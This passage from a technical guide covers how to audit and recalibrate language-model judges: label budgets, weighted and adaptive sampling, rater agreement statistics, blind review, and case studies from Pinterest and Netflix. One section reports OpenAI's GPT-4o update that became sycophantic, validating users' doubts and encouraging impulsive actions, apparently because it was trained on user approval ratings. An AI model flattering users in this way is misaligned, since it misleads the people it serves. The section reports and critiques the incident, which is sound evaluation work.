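The original method makes 200 labels as informative as about 257 labels used alone. In the chat window, where the evaluator and the raters disagree on only 8% of answers, they would be as informative as about 385. The method therefore saves fewer labels where the evaluator is less reliable. If the evaluator can't tell good answers from bad ones, the best λ is zero and PPI++ becomes a plain count of the labels, while Rogan–Gladen divides by a number close to zero.

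Unlike Rogan–Gladen, these methods need labels from the same stream as the scores. When the retailer's assistant got worse in the earlier example, the pass rate fell to 0.725 but the evaluator's error rates stayed the same. In the old labels, the raters and the evaluator differed by zero on average, so prediction-powered inference with those labels would give 0.725. Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates would give the correct 0.70. It is the better choice when the retailer has no new labels but has good reason to think that a and b have not changed.

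Fresh labels don't guarantee a good estimate if the judge is very poor. In the biology comparison, PPI++ used separate labels for each model and correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points that did not include the true lead of 4.8.

### Dividing the label budget

Suppose the evaluator agrees with people on 90% of answers. With n random labels, the 95% margin of error is 1.96·√(0.9 × 0.1/n), which is 3.4 percentage points for 300 labels. If the retailer splits those labels evenly over ten surfaces, each surface gets 30 labels and a margin of about 11 points, so a surface with 90% agreement is hard to tell from one with 80%. A margin of 3.4 points on every surface would take 3,000 labels.

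An equal split also makes the overall figure less precise when some surfaces are much busier than others. Suppose the chat window has 55% of the traffic and nine other surfaces have 5% each. The overall figure must then weight each surface by its traffic. The margins, in percentage points, are as follows:

| Plan for 300 labels | Chat window | Each other surface | Overall margin | Margin on each other surface |
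|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30 | 30 | 6.1 | 11 |
| By traffic | 165 | 15 | 3.4 | 15 |
| 20 each, the rest by traffic | 75 | 25 | 4.1 | 12 |

The mixed plan is a reasonable default because it reduces overall precision only slightly and still checks more than a few items from every surface. A surface where mistakes are dangerous should get more labels than its share of traffic would give it.

Estimating the false-pass rate takes more labels because only bad answers count toward it. A random sample of 300 chat answers contains about 60 bad ones. If the evaluator passes 20% of those, the margin of error is 10 percentage points. Thirty labeled answers from one surface would include about six bad ones, which is too few to estimate the rate.

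A small sample with no errors is also weak evidence. If the evaluator disagreed with people on 9.5% of answers, a random sample of 30 answers would show no disagreements one time in twenty. Meta, which has people review samples of what users see on Facebook and Instagram, faces the same problem with rare violations. It normally publishes a range for the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, such as 0.18% to 0.20%. When reviewers find too few violations to estimate a range, it publishes only an upper limit.

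### Choosing the items

A simple random sample can be drawn without knowing where the errors are likely to be, but most of its labels may go to easy answers. *Stratified sampling* divides the answers into groups and takes a chosen number at random from each. *Uncertainty-based sampling* favours answers on which the evaluator has low confidence, and *disagreement-based sampling* favours answers on which two evaluators differ. The last two methods find more errors per label, but they misstate the overall error rate unless the team corrects for how the answers were selected.

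Suppose the evaluator is uncertain about 5% of 10,000 answers and wrong on 30% of those. It is confident about the other 95% and wrong on 2% of them. The retailer labels 100 answers from each group.

| Group | Answers | Labels | Errors found | Answers each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 500 | 100 | 30 | 5 |
| Confident | 9,500 | 100 | 2 | 95 |

The sample contains 32 errors in 200 labels, a raw error rate of 16%. To correct for unequal chances of selection, the retailer multiplies each error by the number of answers its label stands for, which is one divided by the answer's chance of selection. This *inverse-probability weighting* gives an estimated error rate of (30 × 5 + 2 × 95)/10,000 = 3.4%.

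The confident group contains 190 of the 340 errors, so a team that checked only uncertain answers would miss more than half. If the error rate among confident answers rose from 2% to 6%, the overall rate would more than double to 7.2%, but the team would see no change in the uncertain answers it checked. Confident passes need checking most, because those answers reach customers without further review.

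Weighting removes the bias from an unequal sample, but the estimate may still be imprecise. In the example, finding one more error in the confident group would raise the estimate by almost a full percentage point. The most precise division, called Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to

w·√(e(1 − e))

where w is the group's share of the answers and e is its error rate. Here that means 29 uncertain answers and 171 confident ones.

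| How the retailer picks 200 answers | 95% margin after weighting |
|---|---|
| 100 from each group | 2.6 points |
| Simple random sample | 2.5 points |
| In proportion to group size (10 and 190) | 2.4 points |
| Neyman allocation (29 and 171) | 2.2 points |

Choi and colleagues found a larger increase in error from sampling groups equally when they estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on thousands of questions with known answers. They grouped the questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated 5,000 audits. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points when each group had the same sample size and 2.46 points when samples were proportional to group size. The usual formula gives about 2.8 points for a simple random sample, so stratification reduced the error slightly with proportional samples and increased it considerably with equal ones. The stated confidence didn't have to be accurate,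 because it was used only to group the questions for sampling.

Checking only the answers on which two judges disagree works well for choosing between them, as in the earlier parallel test, but less well for estimating either judge's error rate. In that test, the judges disagreed on 155 of 1,000 answers, and the old judge was wrong on 55 of those. If both judges were also wrong on another 40, an audit of the disagreements would find only 55 of the old judge's 95 errors. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* that different language models often make highly correlated errors, so shared mistakes are a realistic concern.

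### How Pinterest samples content every day

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses weighted sampling to estimate *prevalence*, the share of views that go to content breaking a particular policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for more than a year. An item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. Pinterest adds a small constant to the score so that even items with the lowest scores can be selected.

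If C is an item's number of views, p its chance of selection on each draw, and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

Σ(C·Y/p)/Σ(C/p)

with both sums over the sampled items. Suppose two items have the same number of views, but one has ten times the chance of selection. It will appear in the sample ten times as often, and each appearance will count a tenth as much. The risk score therefore affects which items Pinterest looks at, but it does not decide whether an item counts as a violation.

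Sampling by both risk score and views raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much less informative in a simulation, the 95% interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence.

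Relying too heavily on the score can also make the estimate less precise. In the same simulated population, about 0.5% of items were violations. Using the unmodified score to choose the sample narrowed the interval by 46% compared with ignoring the score. Using the score raised to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample to 20%, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified score, because a few items that were unlikely to be sampled had very large weights.

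Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled items, with a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. Before launching a new measurement, the company compares the model's labels with the majority verdict of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random subsample of the daily items, and the team regularly tests the model on a *gold set*, a collection of items with expert labels. Dobi and colleagues report that labeling with the model is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much.

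Pinterest records where each sampled item's views came from, so it can use the same daily sample to produce estimates by surface, country and age of content instead of drawing a new sample for each question. Estimates for small groups are still imprecise. If 1% of a 50,000-item sample concerned one country, the estimate for that country would be based on only 500 labels.

Pinterest's daily budgets in three policy areas range from 10,000 to 100,000 labels. The smallest weekly change it can reliably detect is typically 5% to 6.5% of the usual prevalence, so it could reliably detect a rise from 1.00% to 1.07%. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check its production results, though they can reproduce the simulations.

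Labeling more items with the model doesn't remove its errors, and those errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million views go to violations, and the model catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless views. It then flags 900 violating views and 999 harmless ones, so the apparent prevalence is nearly double the true figure. Pinterest normally publishes uncorrected figures, but it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's bias is almost as large as the changes the team wants to detect. Dobi and colleagues also found that in many policy areas, ambiguous cases and changes in topic cause more day-to-day variation than sampling error does, and a larger sample would not reduce that variation.

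Labeling costs add up when a company runs hundreds of experiments at once, even if each label is cheap. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, describe how Pinterest reuses labels across experiments. The company divides items into ten ranges of model score and estimates the share of items in each range that belong to a given category. For each new experiment, it multiplies those shares by the traffic in each range. Sampling by views alone would have given each of the higher ranges fewer than 200 of 10,000 labels. Adding the score to the sampling weights gave every range at least 7% of the sample.

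This shortcut assumes that a given score means the same thing in every group. Xu and colleagues used a language model's labels to test this assumption on Pinterest and found that it mostly held. It would fail for the retailer, because a pass is much weaker evidence of a good answer among heat-pump buyers than among the old customers.

### Does adaptive sampling save labels?

An *adaptive* audit uses the labels already collected to decide which items people should check next. In Gao and colleagues' method, people first label at least 30 random items. The method then estimates how unpredictable the human label is for each new item and sets the item's chance of selection in proportion to that estimate. Every item keeps some minimum chance, and inverse-probability weights correct for the unequal chances. The resulting interval is valid whenever the team stops.

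On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 labels to produce an interval 0.10 wide, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by its strongest competitor, RASI. The comparison doesn't show how much of that reduction came from choosing items adaptively and how much came from other differences between the methods. A team that planned to check the results only once could get a 95% interval of the same width from at most 385 randomly chosen labels. An adaptive audit with continuous checking can therefore need more labels than a simple audit with a fixed end date.

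*AURA* (2026) reports a larger reduction in human checking. Its adaptive method had people verify about 3% of a judge's verdicts, and in most tests it matched or beat methods that used 20%. The method aims to correct individual verdicts, and the competing methods included classifiers trained on the verified examples. The result is encouraging for a team that wants to correct many verdicts with few labels, but it does not establish that 3% is enough to measure an evaluator's error rate.

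Choi and colleagues' simulations suggest that the gains can be small when the question is a single overall rate. If the accuracy in each confidence group had been known in advance, the best allocation of 200 labels would have reduced the typical error from 2.46 to 2.41 points. An adaptive audit has to estimate those accuracies from its own labels, so it would probably gain even less from the same groups. The gains could be larger if errors are concentrated in items the retailer can recognise beforehand.

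Drift makes adaptive audits riskier, because a rule learned from old answers may rarely select the new ones where errors are now common. Gao and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that items come from one unchanging distribution, which is what a drift monitor is supposed to test. The minimum chance of selection ensures that no answer is excluded entirely, but a very low minimum makes the estimate erratic. If the retailer checks apparently safe answers with a 1% chance, each error it finds among them counts as 100 errors in the estimate, or one percentage point in a batch of 10,000. A 5% minimum reduces that to 0.2 points, but requires labelling five times as many answers that are probably fine.

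## What if the human raters disagree or change their standard?

The audits described so far count every disagreement between the evaluator and a human label as the evaluator's mistake. That makes sense only if the labels are reliable, but people often disagree with one another or with their own earlier judgments.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two of the retailer's raters label the same 100 answers and agree on 90 of them. Some of that agreement would occur even if they were guessing. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

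κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement we would expect if each rater still passed the same share of answers but picked them at random. The table shows two ways the raters could agree on 90 answers.

| | Each rater passes 80% | Each rater passes 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 75 | 90 |
| Both fail | 15 | 0 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 90.5% |
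| Kappa | 0.69 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Kappa falls sharply in the second column because almost all the answers pass. *AdversaBench* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with describing this paradox of high agreement and low kappa in 1990. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three experts agreed on 99.0% of their labels for one criterion, but their average kappa was 0.17. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), one rater answered yes for all 100 items and another for 98, which gives 98% agreement and a kappa of zero.

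The study of Chinese models therefore relies mainly on Gwet's AC1, which replaces P_e with 2π(1 − π), where π is the raters' average pass rate. AC1 avoids the collapse, but it can hide a problem. It is higher in the table's second column, even though those two raters never failed the same answer. The retailer wants its evaluator to catch bad answers, so it should also check how often one rater fails an answer that the other has failed. In the first column, this happens 15 times out of 20.

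Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible than kappa. It allows for missing labels and varying numbers of raters, and on an ordered scale it can treat a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement (*Rating Roulette*, 2025). *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used it to measure agreement among three people who rated a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. All three gave the same score for grounding in sources on 35 of 39 answers (alpha 0.89), but the same score for correctness on only 24 of 43 (alpha 0.69). A majority label looks the same whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1, so the retailer should store the individual votes.

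Agreement also needs to be calculated separately for each criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The average kappa was 0.66, but values ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across judges and criteria.

### Severity, mistakes and legitimate disagreement

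Some raters can be stricter than others, just as some evaluators can. Suppose one rater would pass 75% of the retailer's answers and another would pass 85%. If they share the work equally in June, 80% of the answers pass. If the stricter rater leaves and the other does all the work in July, the pass rate rises to 85%, although neither the answers nor anyone's standard has changed. The retailer can measure such differences by giving the raters some of the same answers. It should also assign answers to raters at random, because a surface whose answers always go to the strictest rater will look worse than it is.

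Some disagreements come from mistakes. A rater may misread an answer or forget that the returns window is now 14 days, and would correct the label when shown the relevant rule. Other disagreements remain after everyone has read the same rule. Two careful people may differ on whether a correct but curt reply is acceptable, and each may repeat their own verdict a month later.

Adding raters helps when they make mistakes, but it doesn't resolve real differences of opinion. If each rater makes independent mistakes on 10% of answers, a majority of three is wrong on only 2.8%. But suppose 30% of customers find a reply rude. A majority of three randomly chosen customers will call it acceptable 78% of the time, and a majority of 15 will do so 95% of the time. The larger panel makes the label more stable, but 30% of customers still find the reply rude. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) point out in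 *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that on subjects such as hate speech, this variety of views can be worth keeping.

Raters can also agree with one another and all be wrong. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both reliability (agreement between raters) and correctness (agreement with expert labels). Low reliability suggests that the policy is unclear or the training has failed. High reliability with low correctness suggests that the raters share a misunderstanding. On an expert-labelled set of adult content, a majority vote of three non-experts was only 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single non-expert.

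### Whose judgement should be the reference?

When new users differ from the raters, who should provide the reference labels depends on what the labels measure. A heating engineer can tell whether an answer about heat pumps is correct, but people who speak the customers' variety of Spanish should judge whether a Spanish reply sounds polite. They should read the original reply, because a translation may change its tone.

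Using the wrong raters can make an evaluator look more accurate than it is. Raters without technical training may miss the same errors in heat-pump answers as the evaluator does. They would then agree with the evaluator and with one another, and the audit would show few problems.

A mixed panel may not solve the problem, because two existing raters who agree can outvote a single Spanish-speaking customer. It is better to have both groups label the same 100 or so answers separately. If their labels match, the existing raters are probably adequate. If they don't, the raters' reasons may show that one group lacks relevant knowledge. When both views are defensible, the retailer has to choose a standard, perhaps a different one for each market, because an agreement statistic doesn't show which standard is better.

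### Criteria that change during grading

Raters may also change their criteria as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) asked nine software practitioners to build automatic checks for a model that extracted well-known names from tweets. The participants graded the model's outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen selected the checks that best matched those grades.

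Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which *most* of the entities were proper nouns. Another participant began to doubt whether a rule against hashtags should also exclude "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike". Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Participants needed to grade outputs to work out the criteria they were grading by.

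One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. This would raise an agreement score while making the labels less accurate.

If the retailer's raters label all the chat answers before the app answers, a change in their criteria will look like a difference between chat and app. Shuffling the answers prevents this. The retailer can also start with a practice round, revise the guidelines, and then have the raters regrade the early answers. It should record which version of the guidelines applied to each label.

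Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria ever settle completely, because the criteria depend on the outputs people have seen. But their participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the study can't show what happens over months.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher saw the same human-written idea in both rounds, alongside AI-generated ideas that differed between rounds. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 on a 10-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01.

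A shift of this size would take about 200 participants to detect reliably, so the study is not clear evidence that the average standard moved, despite the paper's title. It shows more clearly that individual ratings are inconsistent. The intraclass correlation between the two rounds was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings, and a single researcher's rating had to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from noise.

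The researchers found no significant change in how much weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. That doesn't contradict the earlier study, because everyone rated the same eight qualities in both rounds and could not add new ones.

Zhang, Wang and Chen also fitted a language-model evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, which looks like an improvement. But the repeated idea had risen by 0.44, so the corrected change was

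0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15

The 95% interval for this figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the evaluator may have helped, harmed or made no difference. Repeating only one idea per person gives a noisy correction, and repeating several would be better. The retailer could make the same correction using the old answers that its current raters relabel.

### Netflix's weekly check

Netflix uses language-model judges to check short explanations of its recommendations, such as a sentence comparing a new film to one the member has watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, published in August 2026, describes how the company monitored those judges during a five-week test on its mobile app. The test covered tens of millions of members, and the judges assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week.

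Each week, Netflix drew about 300 explanations for human review. The sample included fixed shares of those that had passed at once, passed after revision or failed repeatedly, and it favoured newer titles, where drift was most likely. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict became the reference label.

Netflix calculated three measures for the judge and for each rater: the share of good explanations that passed, the share of bad ones that failed, and the share of bad ones that failed for the reason the human reviewers had given. Separate measures for good and bad items matter because a judge that rarely fails anything can still have high overall agreement. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models checking feedback on faulty programs accepted at least 96% of the valid feedback but caught at most 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback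 was invalid, so their overall accuracy was still high. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern on a set of grammar questions. Models agreed with the human majority slightly more often than a five-person panel did, but they found only 9% to 20% of the faulty items, while one person found 47%.

Netflix raised an alert if the judge's result on any measure fell below

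average rater − 2 × standard deviation between raters

Netflix applied the rule to the whole sample and separately to new titles. An alert would start an automatic revision of the judge's rubric, which a person had to approve before Netflix used it. The judge stayed above the limit on every measure throughout the five-week test, so this process never ran on the live service. The test therefore doesn't show whether the rule would catch real drift.

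The limit is unreliable with only three raters. If raters in general have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the standard deviation of three randomly chosen raters will be between 0.9 and 6.9 points in 90% of samples. The allowed gap between the judge and the average rater could therefore be 2 points one week and 14 the next. If the judge performed like a randomly chosen fourth rater and all their results were normally distributed, each check would have about an 11% chance of a false alert. Thirty checks (five weeks, three measures and two samples) would produce about three false alerts. Netflix's judge produced none, which suggests that it did at least as well as a typical rater, although the checks overlap and so provide less evidence than 30 separate ones.

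Comparing everyone with the majority label also gives the raters an advantage, because each rater's own label counts toward the majority. Suppose three raters and a judge are each right 90% of the time, independently. Each rater matches the majority 91% of the time, but the judge matches it only 88% of the time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) avoids this by leaving out one rater at a time and comparing that rater and the judge with the remaining raters. This test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement by repeatedly replacing one human label per item with the judge's and checking whether agreement within the panel falls too far. About 100 items are often enough. Both tests show whether the judge could stand in for one of the raters, but neither can detect a mistake that the whole panel shares.

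A more serious problem is that the limit drops when raters disagree more.

| | Three raters' results | Average | Standard deviation | Alert below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier week | 88%, 90%, 92% | 90% | 2 points | 86% |
| Later week | 75%, 85%, 95% | 85% | 10 points | 65% |

In the later week, a judge whose result had fallen from 89% to 70% would trigger no alert. Netflix widens the band deliberately, so that the judge isn't penalised for a sample that people also find hard. But raters may also disagree more because the guidelines are out of date or new raters have had too little training. The retailer could estimate the normal spread from many weeks, set a minimum result that doesn't depend on the raters, and investigate any lasting rise in their disagreement.

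### Relabelling under a new policy

Pinterest has a more formal way to change its standard. It records the policy version behind each label in its gold set and keeps old versions of the set unchanged. To find new items for its policy specialists to label, it uses a model to look for content unlike anything already in the set.

When a policy changes, the specialists relabel the existing set under the new rules. Tian and colleagues call the difference between the old and new labels the *policy delta*. It shows which kinds of content the change affects before Pinterest alters its enforcement. The company then tests its human reviewers and language models against the new labels only.

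Some labels may change on a second reading even if the policy stays the same, as with the retailer's re-rated answers. To measure this, Pinterest could have the specialists relabel a random part of the set under the old policy too. It would also help to report accuracy separately for items whose labels changed and items whose labels did not, because improvement on the new rules could hide a decline on the unchanged ones. Tian and colleagues, however, argue that overall accuracy is enough to reveal such a decline.

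Pinterest also uses the gold set for continuous monitoring. It tests its language model on newly added items to see whether the model still handles current content. It also retests the same model and prompt on an old version of the set, where a change in results would point to a technical fault.

The file-storage company Dropbox relies on simpler checks for its search assistant, Dash. Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia (2025), in *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*, report that people labelled a sample of outputs every few weeks. If the judge disagreed with the labels, the team changed the judge's prompt or underlying model. Engineers also reviewed 5% to 10% of the regression tests for each release. Dropbox used specialised judges for some languages and technical subjects. These checks can reveal when a judge no longer agrees with human reviewers, but Kulkarni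 and colleagues describe no procedure for relabelling old examples when the standard changes.

### Problems that agreement scores miss

Netflix's reviewers found recurring problems that the agreement scores did not reveal. In some borderline cases, the right verdict depended on how confidently the explanation was worded. Other problems occurred mainly in particular genres. For example, two stand-up specials might share tags but come from such different cultural contexts that comparing them made little sense. Some explanations met every criterion but were confusing or oddly framed.

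The agreement scores can miss such problems because the raters and the judge follow the same guidelines. If no rule covers an odd comparison, both will pass it and agree perfectly. Netflix therefore has its writing experts revise the guidelines when a problem keeps recurring, then retunes the affected judges. The retailer could ask in its own reviews whether anything seems wrong that the criteria don't cover.

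Companies also have to decide how much weight to give such comments. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company handled them before releasing an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o. The update generally did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly identified sycophancy, which OpenAI had no pre-release test for.

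OpenAI released the update because users responded positively, but later said this was the wrong decision. The updated model validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial also relied on users' approval, so it partly measured the same thing. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release based on testers' impressions if necessary, even when the metrics are good.

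This case shows that testers' informal impressions can reveal a problem the measurements miss. But OpenAI does not report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much to trust such doubts. A team could reasonably investigate them before launch by having testers compare old and new answers to the same questions without knowing which is which. This could turn a vague concern into something the team can measure.

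### Blind review

A reviewer who sees the evaluator's verdict first is more likely to agree with it. Schroeder and colleagues tested this in a pre-registered experiment with 410 online workers. Their main dataset had 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people chose themes for each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some people worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions, as text or already highlighted.

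| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that a majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score combines the share of human labels that GPT-4 found with the share of GPT-4's labels that matched the human ones. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the entire increase came from changes in the human labels. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not remove the effect. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. The majority found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with text suggestions.

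The suggestions might have helped people notice themes they would have missed, but higher agreement can't show whether the labels improved. The experiment also used subjective themes and general online workers, and experts or people with clearer rules may be less easily influenced. Language models can have a similar problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that the scores of seven out of eight models shifted clearly when their prompts included information about an earlier score. A second judge should therefore not see the first judge's verdict either.

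This bias can hide drift. In the retailer's app, raters working independently disagreed with the evaluator on 34 of 200 answers, or 17%. If seeing the verdict had led them to accept it in half of those cases, the measured disagreement would have been 8.5%. The retailer's running audit is designed to detect a rate above 10%, so it probably wouldn't have raised an alarm.

In a *blind review*, raters see the customer's question, the answer and the relevant policy, but not the evaluator's score, its written objections or other raters' votes. They also shouldn't know why the retailer selected the answer, since learning that the evaluator was unsure, for example, would give them a hint. The retailer should present passed and failed answers in random order.

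A critic may still notice an error that the rater missed. The retailer can show raters the critic's objections after they submit a verdict, and store any revised verdict separately. But if the retailer asks raters to reconsider only the 34 disagreements, every change will move a label towards the evaluator's verdict, so the disagreement rate can only fall. A fair second look also has to include some answers on which the raters and the evaluator agreed.

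## What should be done when an evaluator no longer fits?

Suppose blind labels confirm that the retailer's evaluator passes too many bad answers about heat pumps. The team could move the threshold, convert the scores to a new scale, rewrite the rubric, retrain the evaluator, return to an earlier version or have people judge the answers instead. The wrong choice can do harm. If the assistant has got worse, for example, lowering the threshold restores the pass rate by letting more bad answers through.

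| What the checks found | Suitable action |
|---|---|
| The mix of customers changed, but the evaluator is accurate in every group | Leave the evaluator alone and report scores by group |
| The assistant's answers got worse | Repair the assistant |
| Scores shifted, but good answers still tend to score above bad ones | Move the threshold or recalibrate, separately for each affected slice |
| An update changed the order of the answers or flattened the scores | Return to the previous version and rescore what the new one scored |
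| An unchanged evaluator can't tell good from bad among new inputs | Send those decisions to people while the team adds missing context, revises the rubric or retrains |
| The human standard changed | Relabel, revise the rubric and rescore past items that still matter |

Restoring the evaluator's previous version is quick, but it only reverses changes to the evaluator itself. It would not help with the retailer's heat pump answers, because last year's version was no better at judging them. Human review works for almost any cause of drift, but it takes time. If a fifth of the retailer's 1,000 weekly answers concern heat pumps and each takes three minutes to check, reviewing them takes ten hours a week.

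*Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang, 2026) describes a release process for financial-crime software that sends a case to people when its judges disagree or report low confidence. That rule would miss the heat-pump errors if the evaluator passes them confidently, so the retailer should have people review the whole slice.

### What a new scale can repair

A *monotone* recalibration gives each score a new value without moving a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one. Whether this helps depends on where good and bad answers lie on the old scale. Here are two possibilities for 100 good and 100 bad heat-pump answers.

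| Score | Shifted scale | Lost ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 5 good, 35 bad | 5 good, 35 bad |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10 good, 40 bad | 30 good, 20 bad |
| 0.7 or above | 85 good, 25 bad | 65 good, 45 bad |

With the threshold at 0.5, the evaluator passes 95 good answers and 65 bad ones in both cases. Each band also holds the same number of answers in both, so the retailer needs labels to tell the cases apart. Raising the threshold to 0.7 stops 40 of the bad answers and 10 of the good ones if the scale has shifted, but 20 bad and 30 good if the ranking is lost. If the ranking is lost, about 60% of the answers in each of the upper two bands are good. An accurate recalibration would give them all a score of about 0.6, which doesn't help to separate the good answers from the bad.

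Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any strictly increasing conversion leaves unchanged the chance that a random good answer outscores a random bad one, because it never changes which of two answers scores higher. For the bands above, counting ties as half, that chance is 0.81 for the shifted scale and 0.65 for the lost ranking, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

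For pass/fail verdicts, recalibrating the scores and then applying a fixed cutoff has the same effect as moving the threshold. Recalibration is more useful when the team needs probabilities. If passing a bad answer is four times as bad as failing a good one, the evaluator should pass an answer only if it has a more than 80% chance of being good (4/(4 + 1)). Even on the shifted scale, only 77% of the answers in the top band are good, so the retailer would need a higher threshold or human review.

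Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested 17 calibration methods in *Quantiles, Not Points*, using five datasets with human ratings from 1 to 5. Their preferred method, *quantile matching*, aligns the judge's score distribution with the human one. If the judge gives 60% of answers a 4 or less and people give 60% a 3 or less, the judge's 4 becomes a 3. Quantile matching reduced the median error from about 0.77 points to 0.53. But the median rank correlation with human ratings, pooled across methods and datasets, was 0.494 both before and after calibration. A matching distribution is weak evidence of accuracy, because even a judge that scored at random would match the human distribution after this conversion.

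The calibration needed few labels. After 100 labels, methods that learned from one label or small batch at a time were typically within about 9% of their lowest error, and after 200 they were within 5% to 6%. The task mattered more than the method, and no method worked well on a benchmark whose rubric changes from item to item. Subasic and colleagues recommend fitting a separate conversion for each task.

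Some monotone conversions also lose information. *Isotonic regression* fits a rising step function, which can merge several old scores into one. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the method reduced one judge's rank agreement with people from 0.62 to 0.54 on a set of summaries, because many 5s became 4s. For some weak judges, it converted every score to the same value. That can be correct when higher scores don't go with better answers, and it suggests that the judge needs replacing.

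### Can a team reuse a calibration from another domain?

Local labels cost money, so the retailer might want to reuse a conversion that worked in the chat window. Afrin and Shihab published an audit of this practice in September 2026. They gave judges a reference answer and asked for the probability that another answer was correct. The questions came from eight domains, including mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and code. They then fitted a conversion to a judge's scores in one domain and applied it to the same judge's scores in another, for a total of 1,176 transfers. The 13 judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and twelve small open-weight models, and the answers came from two small models.

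Reusing a conversion in a new domain can give wrong scores even if the share of correct answers is the same as in the old domain. Afrin and Shihab call the difference between these shares the *accuracy gap* and give an example in which it is zero. Half the answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75. In the old domain, 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are correct. In the new domain, these percentages are reversed. Half of all answers are correct in both domains, but in the new one every score differs from its group's share of correct answers by 0.50.

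The gap was a weak warning sign in practice too. Its correlation with the change in error after a transfer was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Afrin and Shihab also used the gap to build a test that can prove a conversion is bad but not that it is good. With 16 labels from the new domain, the test rejected no conversions. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it detected only 13% of the bad ones.

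Fitting a new conversion to the 16 labels worked better. The table shows how often a conversion made the scores less accurate in the 448 main transfers. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of each score by a constant, so a constant of 2 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75. *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another.

| Method | Fitted in the old domain | Fitted on 16 labels from the new domain |
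|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

The paper's abstract compares the 34% with the 9%, but those results differ in both the method and the source of the labels. Local labels made little difference to temperature scaling, and the intervals around 13% and 9% overlap almost completely. Platt scaling gained much more from local labels.

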